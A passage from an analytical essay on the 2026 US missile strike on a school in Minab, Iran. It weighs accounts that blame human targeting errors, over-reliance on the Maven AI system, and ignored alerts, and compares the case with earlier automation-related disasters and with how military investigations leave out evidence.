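On 28 February 2026, the first day of the American and Israeli war against Iran, two American Tomahawk missiles hit an elementary school and its grounds in the southern town of Minab. The death toll is uncertain. Iranian state media reported that 168 children and 14 teachers were killed, according to The New Arab's *US ignored intelligence warnings before deadly Minab school strike, report reveals*. Drop Site News interviewed teachers, parents and first responders and counted at least 156 dead, including 120 children and 26 teachers, according to WBOI's *New report details airstrike on Iranian school* (2026).

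Shortly after the strike, Fox News' *Hegseth announces Pentagon probe into deadly strike on Iranian school* (2026) quoted an Iranian-American journalist who doubted the toll because every figure came from the Iranian government's side. Drop Site's count partly answers this objection because it is based on interviews and is lower than the official count. Bloomberg's figure of at least 123 children is close to Drop Site's.

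The school stood on land that had been part of a compound of Iran's Revolutionary Guard. By 2017, walls and separate entrances divided it from the base, and a satellite image from 2018 shows a football pitch and play markings. Los Angeles Times' *Inside the U.S. ‘kill chain’ that destroyed an Iranian school* (2026), which carries a Bloomberg investigation, reports that one American analyst noticed changes as early as 2019 but recorded them in a system not connected to the main targeting database. The school also had its own website, according to The Business Standard's *Bombed Iranian girls' school had vivid website and yearslong online presence*.

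In March, Albergotti (2026) argued in *Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike* that people were at fault, although many critics had at first blamed AI. His sources, who included former military officials, blamed the people who built the target list and failed to notice or record the changes. He thought AI would have been unlikely to make this mistake, because software can compare satellite images taken years apart, and a simple internet search would have found the school. Reviewers would normally have checked the target again in the last day or two before the strike, but a recent image of some buildings inside a supposed military compound would have given them little reason for doubt unless they compared it with an older one.

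Officials involved in the Pentagon's internal investigation later told Bloomberg that the intelligence was indeed outdated, but that some Central Command staff had also relied too much on the AI in Maven. The staff used it to do in minutes much of the work on target lists that had once taken hours. Some expected it to flag old or inconsistent intelligence, though it is unclear why. Palantir said that it is not responsible for the underlying data and that there is no evidence its software was at fault. After the strike, the company added a function that re-examines the intelligence behind a target. A person familiar with the work said the function has already caught some anomalies, but did not say how many false alarms it raises.

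CNN's sources gave a third account. They said, The New Arab reports, that the Pentagon's target-development platform did contain alerts to recheck old intelligence, but that officials repeatedly ignored them for "expediency". A better alert might have saved the children if the software gave no warning and staff assumed from this that the target was sound. Psychologists attribute that kind of omission to automation bias. But if officials ignored the alerts they had, another one might not have helped. Both accounts could be partly true, because a program can warn that a file is old without detecting that a photograph contradicts it. CNN's sources may also have meant a different program from Maven.

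In all of these accounts, people recorded the wrong information and people later approved the strike. Lyngaas reports that Hegseth, speaking generally about the military's use of AI, told senators it was "not making lethal decisions". That is probably true, but software can still contribute to a wrong decision that a person makes.

The staff also had little time. The administration demanded an overwhelming first attack, and American forces hit more than 1,000 targets in 24 hours. Hegseth had cut Central Command's team for preventing civilian harm from ten people to one, and nobody from such a team reviewed the site. The officials could not say whether a review would have caught the error. But the planners had more time than the Patriot crew, who were reacting to something that would arrive in a minute. The school had been visible for years, and the planners could have checked it before the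 war without delaying anything.

A machine with the authority to approve the strike would have attacked the same building if it used the same database. Software with no added authority might well have prevented the attack by comparing old and new images of every target, if a person had to explain each difference before the target could go forward.

Albergotti reports that more than 120 Democrats in Congress wrote to Hegseth in March, asking how far the military had used AI in its strikes on Iran and whether the Pentagon planned to investigate the school strike as a war crime. In June senators tried to block Hegseth's travel funds until the Pentagon handed over its findings, according to ABC News' *Senators seek to block Hegseth travel funds until Pentagon releases report* (2026). Lawmakers demanded the findings again in July, according to Stewart and Ali's *Lawmakers demand Pentagon release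 findings from probe of Iran school strike* (2026).

Officials told The Intercept's *Pentagon Report* (2026) that a preliminary military investigation had found by early March that American forces carried out the strike. The government has not published that finding or publicly accepted responsibility. President Trump said in July that he doubted anyone would ever be able to say what happened.

The latest published finding by an official body came in September, when the United Nations fact-finding mission on Iran reported reasonable grounds to believe that the strike was a war crime. It said that the United States had not done everything feasible to verify the target and that this failure "went beyond negligence". The mission is not a court, and a White House spokeswoman dismissed the UN Human Rights Council, to which it reports, according to Zee News' *Did AI and preventable intelligence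 errors cause the Minab school strike*. The duty to verify a target applies whether an analyst or a program proposed it, so the finding does not depend on AI's role in the strike.

### Why neither side can generalise from these cases

Taken alone, the Vincennes case could support trusting a warship's computers over its crew, while the Tornado case could support distrusting the computers. A person approved the shot in the Vincennes, Tornado and Minab cases, so having a human in the loop is clearly not enough to prevent such failures. Removing that person would have helped in at most one case, the Vincennes, and then only if the officers had set the right rule for Aegis beforehand.

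In all four failures, the correct information probably existed but did not reach the person or program that needed it. The London crews knew where their ambulances were. Aegis had recorded that the airliner was climbing. A headquarters would probably have had a better picture of the sky over Kuwait than a battery without its communications equipment. An analyst had noticed the changes at the school. A better connection or a clearer display might have prevented each of these errors, regardless of who made the final decision.

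Hindsight makes this pattern look stronger than it is. After almost any disaster, investigators can find someone who had the right information. But at the time, it was mixed in with thousands of other reports, many irrelevant or wrong, and nobody knew which would matter.

The cases also differ in what caused the time pressure. The crews of the Vincennes and the Patriots believed a missile or a fighter was about to hit them, and if they had been right, waiting could have killed them. In London, the managers set the deadline, and before Minab, the administration did. The argument that machines must decide because people are too slow fits the first two cases much better than the last two.

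### What investigations leave out

Investigations start from failures, so error rates have to come from other records. The rate also depends on what the failures are counted against, as the Patriot shootdowns show. Two friendly aircraft out of 11 engagements is 18%, the figure an officer needs when deciding whether to trust a Patriot's alarm. Measured against 41,000 sorties, the same two losses are about one in 20,000, which is closer to what a pilot needs to know when judging whether it is safe to fly near a Patriot.

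Near misses seldom lead to a public report. If a targeter notices that a "barracks" is a school and deletes it from the target list, there are no deaths to investigate. The same is true when software catches an analyst's mistake. Reports on disasters therefore leave out most of the evidence for the value of both human review and automatic checks.

What investigators publish also depends on the organisation they investigate. The authority that managed London's ambulance service commissioned the inquiry into the service, but the inquiry criticised the authority's managers for accepting false assurances. The Pentagon's public report on the Vincennes did not disclose that the ship was inside Iranian waters when it fired, a fact Crowe acknowledged four years later.

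In a more recent case from the same war as Minab, an Army report concluded that "every effort" had been made to protect six American soldiers killed by an Iranian drone strike in Kuwait. But some soldiers' sworn statements in the report describe poor defences, and more than 50 of its pages are blank, according to The Straits Times' *Army made ‘every effort’ to prevent deaths from Iranian drone in Kuwait* (2026). In CBS News' *Army investigation defends handling of deadly Iranian drone strike*, relatives of the dead said they were frustrated by the lack of accountability.

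The public has not seen even a redacted report on Minab. Almost everything known about the Pentagon's findings comes from anonymous officials, who chose what to reveal and may want to protect their own units. An official told the Associated Press (2026) that the military had evidence almost immediately that the school had been hit. By October the report had been nearly complete for months, but senior Pentagon officials planned to withhold it until after the November elections at the earliest, according to The Straits Times' *Pentagon plans to hold report on Iran school strike past November midterms*.

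The House version of the annual defence bill would require the Pentagon to give the report to the House Armed Services Committee. Congress had not agreed on a final bill by mid-November, according to The Legal 500's *The 2026 Midterms And The National Security Outlook* (2026). Even if the provision becomes law, the Pentagon would have 30 days after the report is complete to hand it over, so it could postpone the deadline by saying the investigation is still going on.
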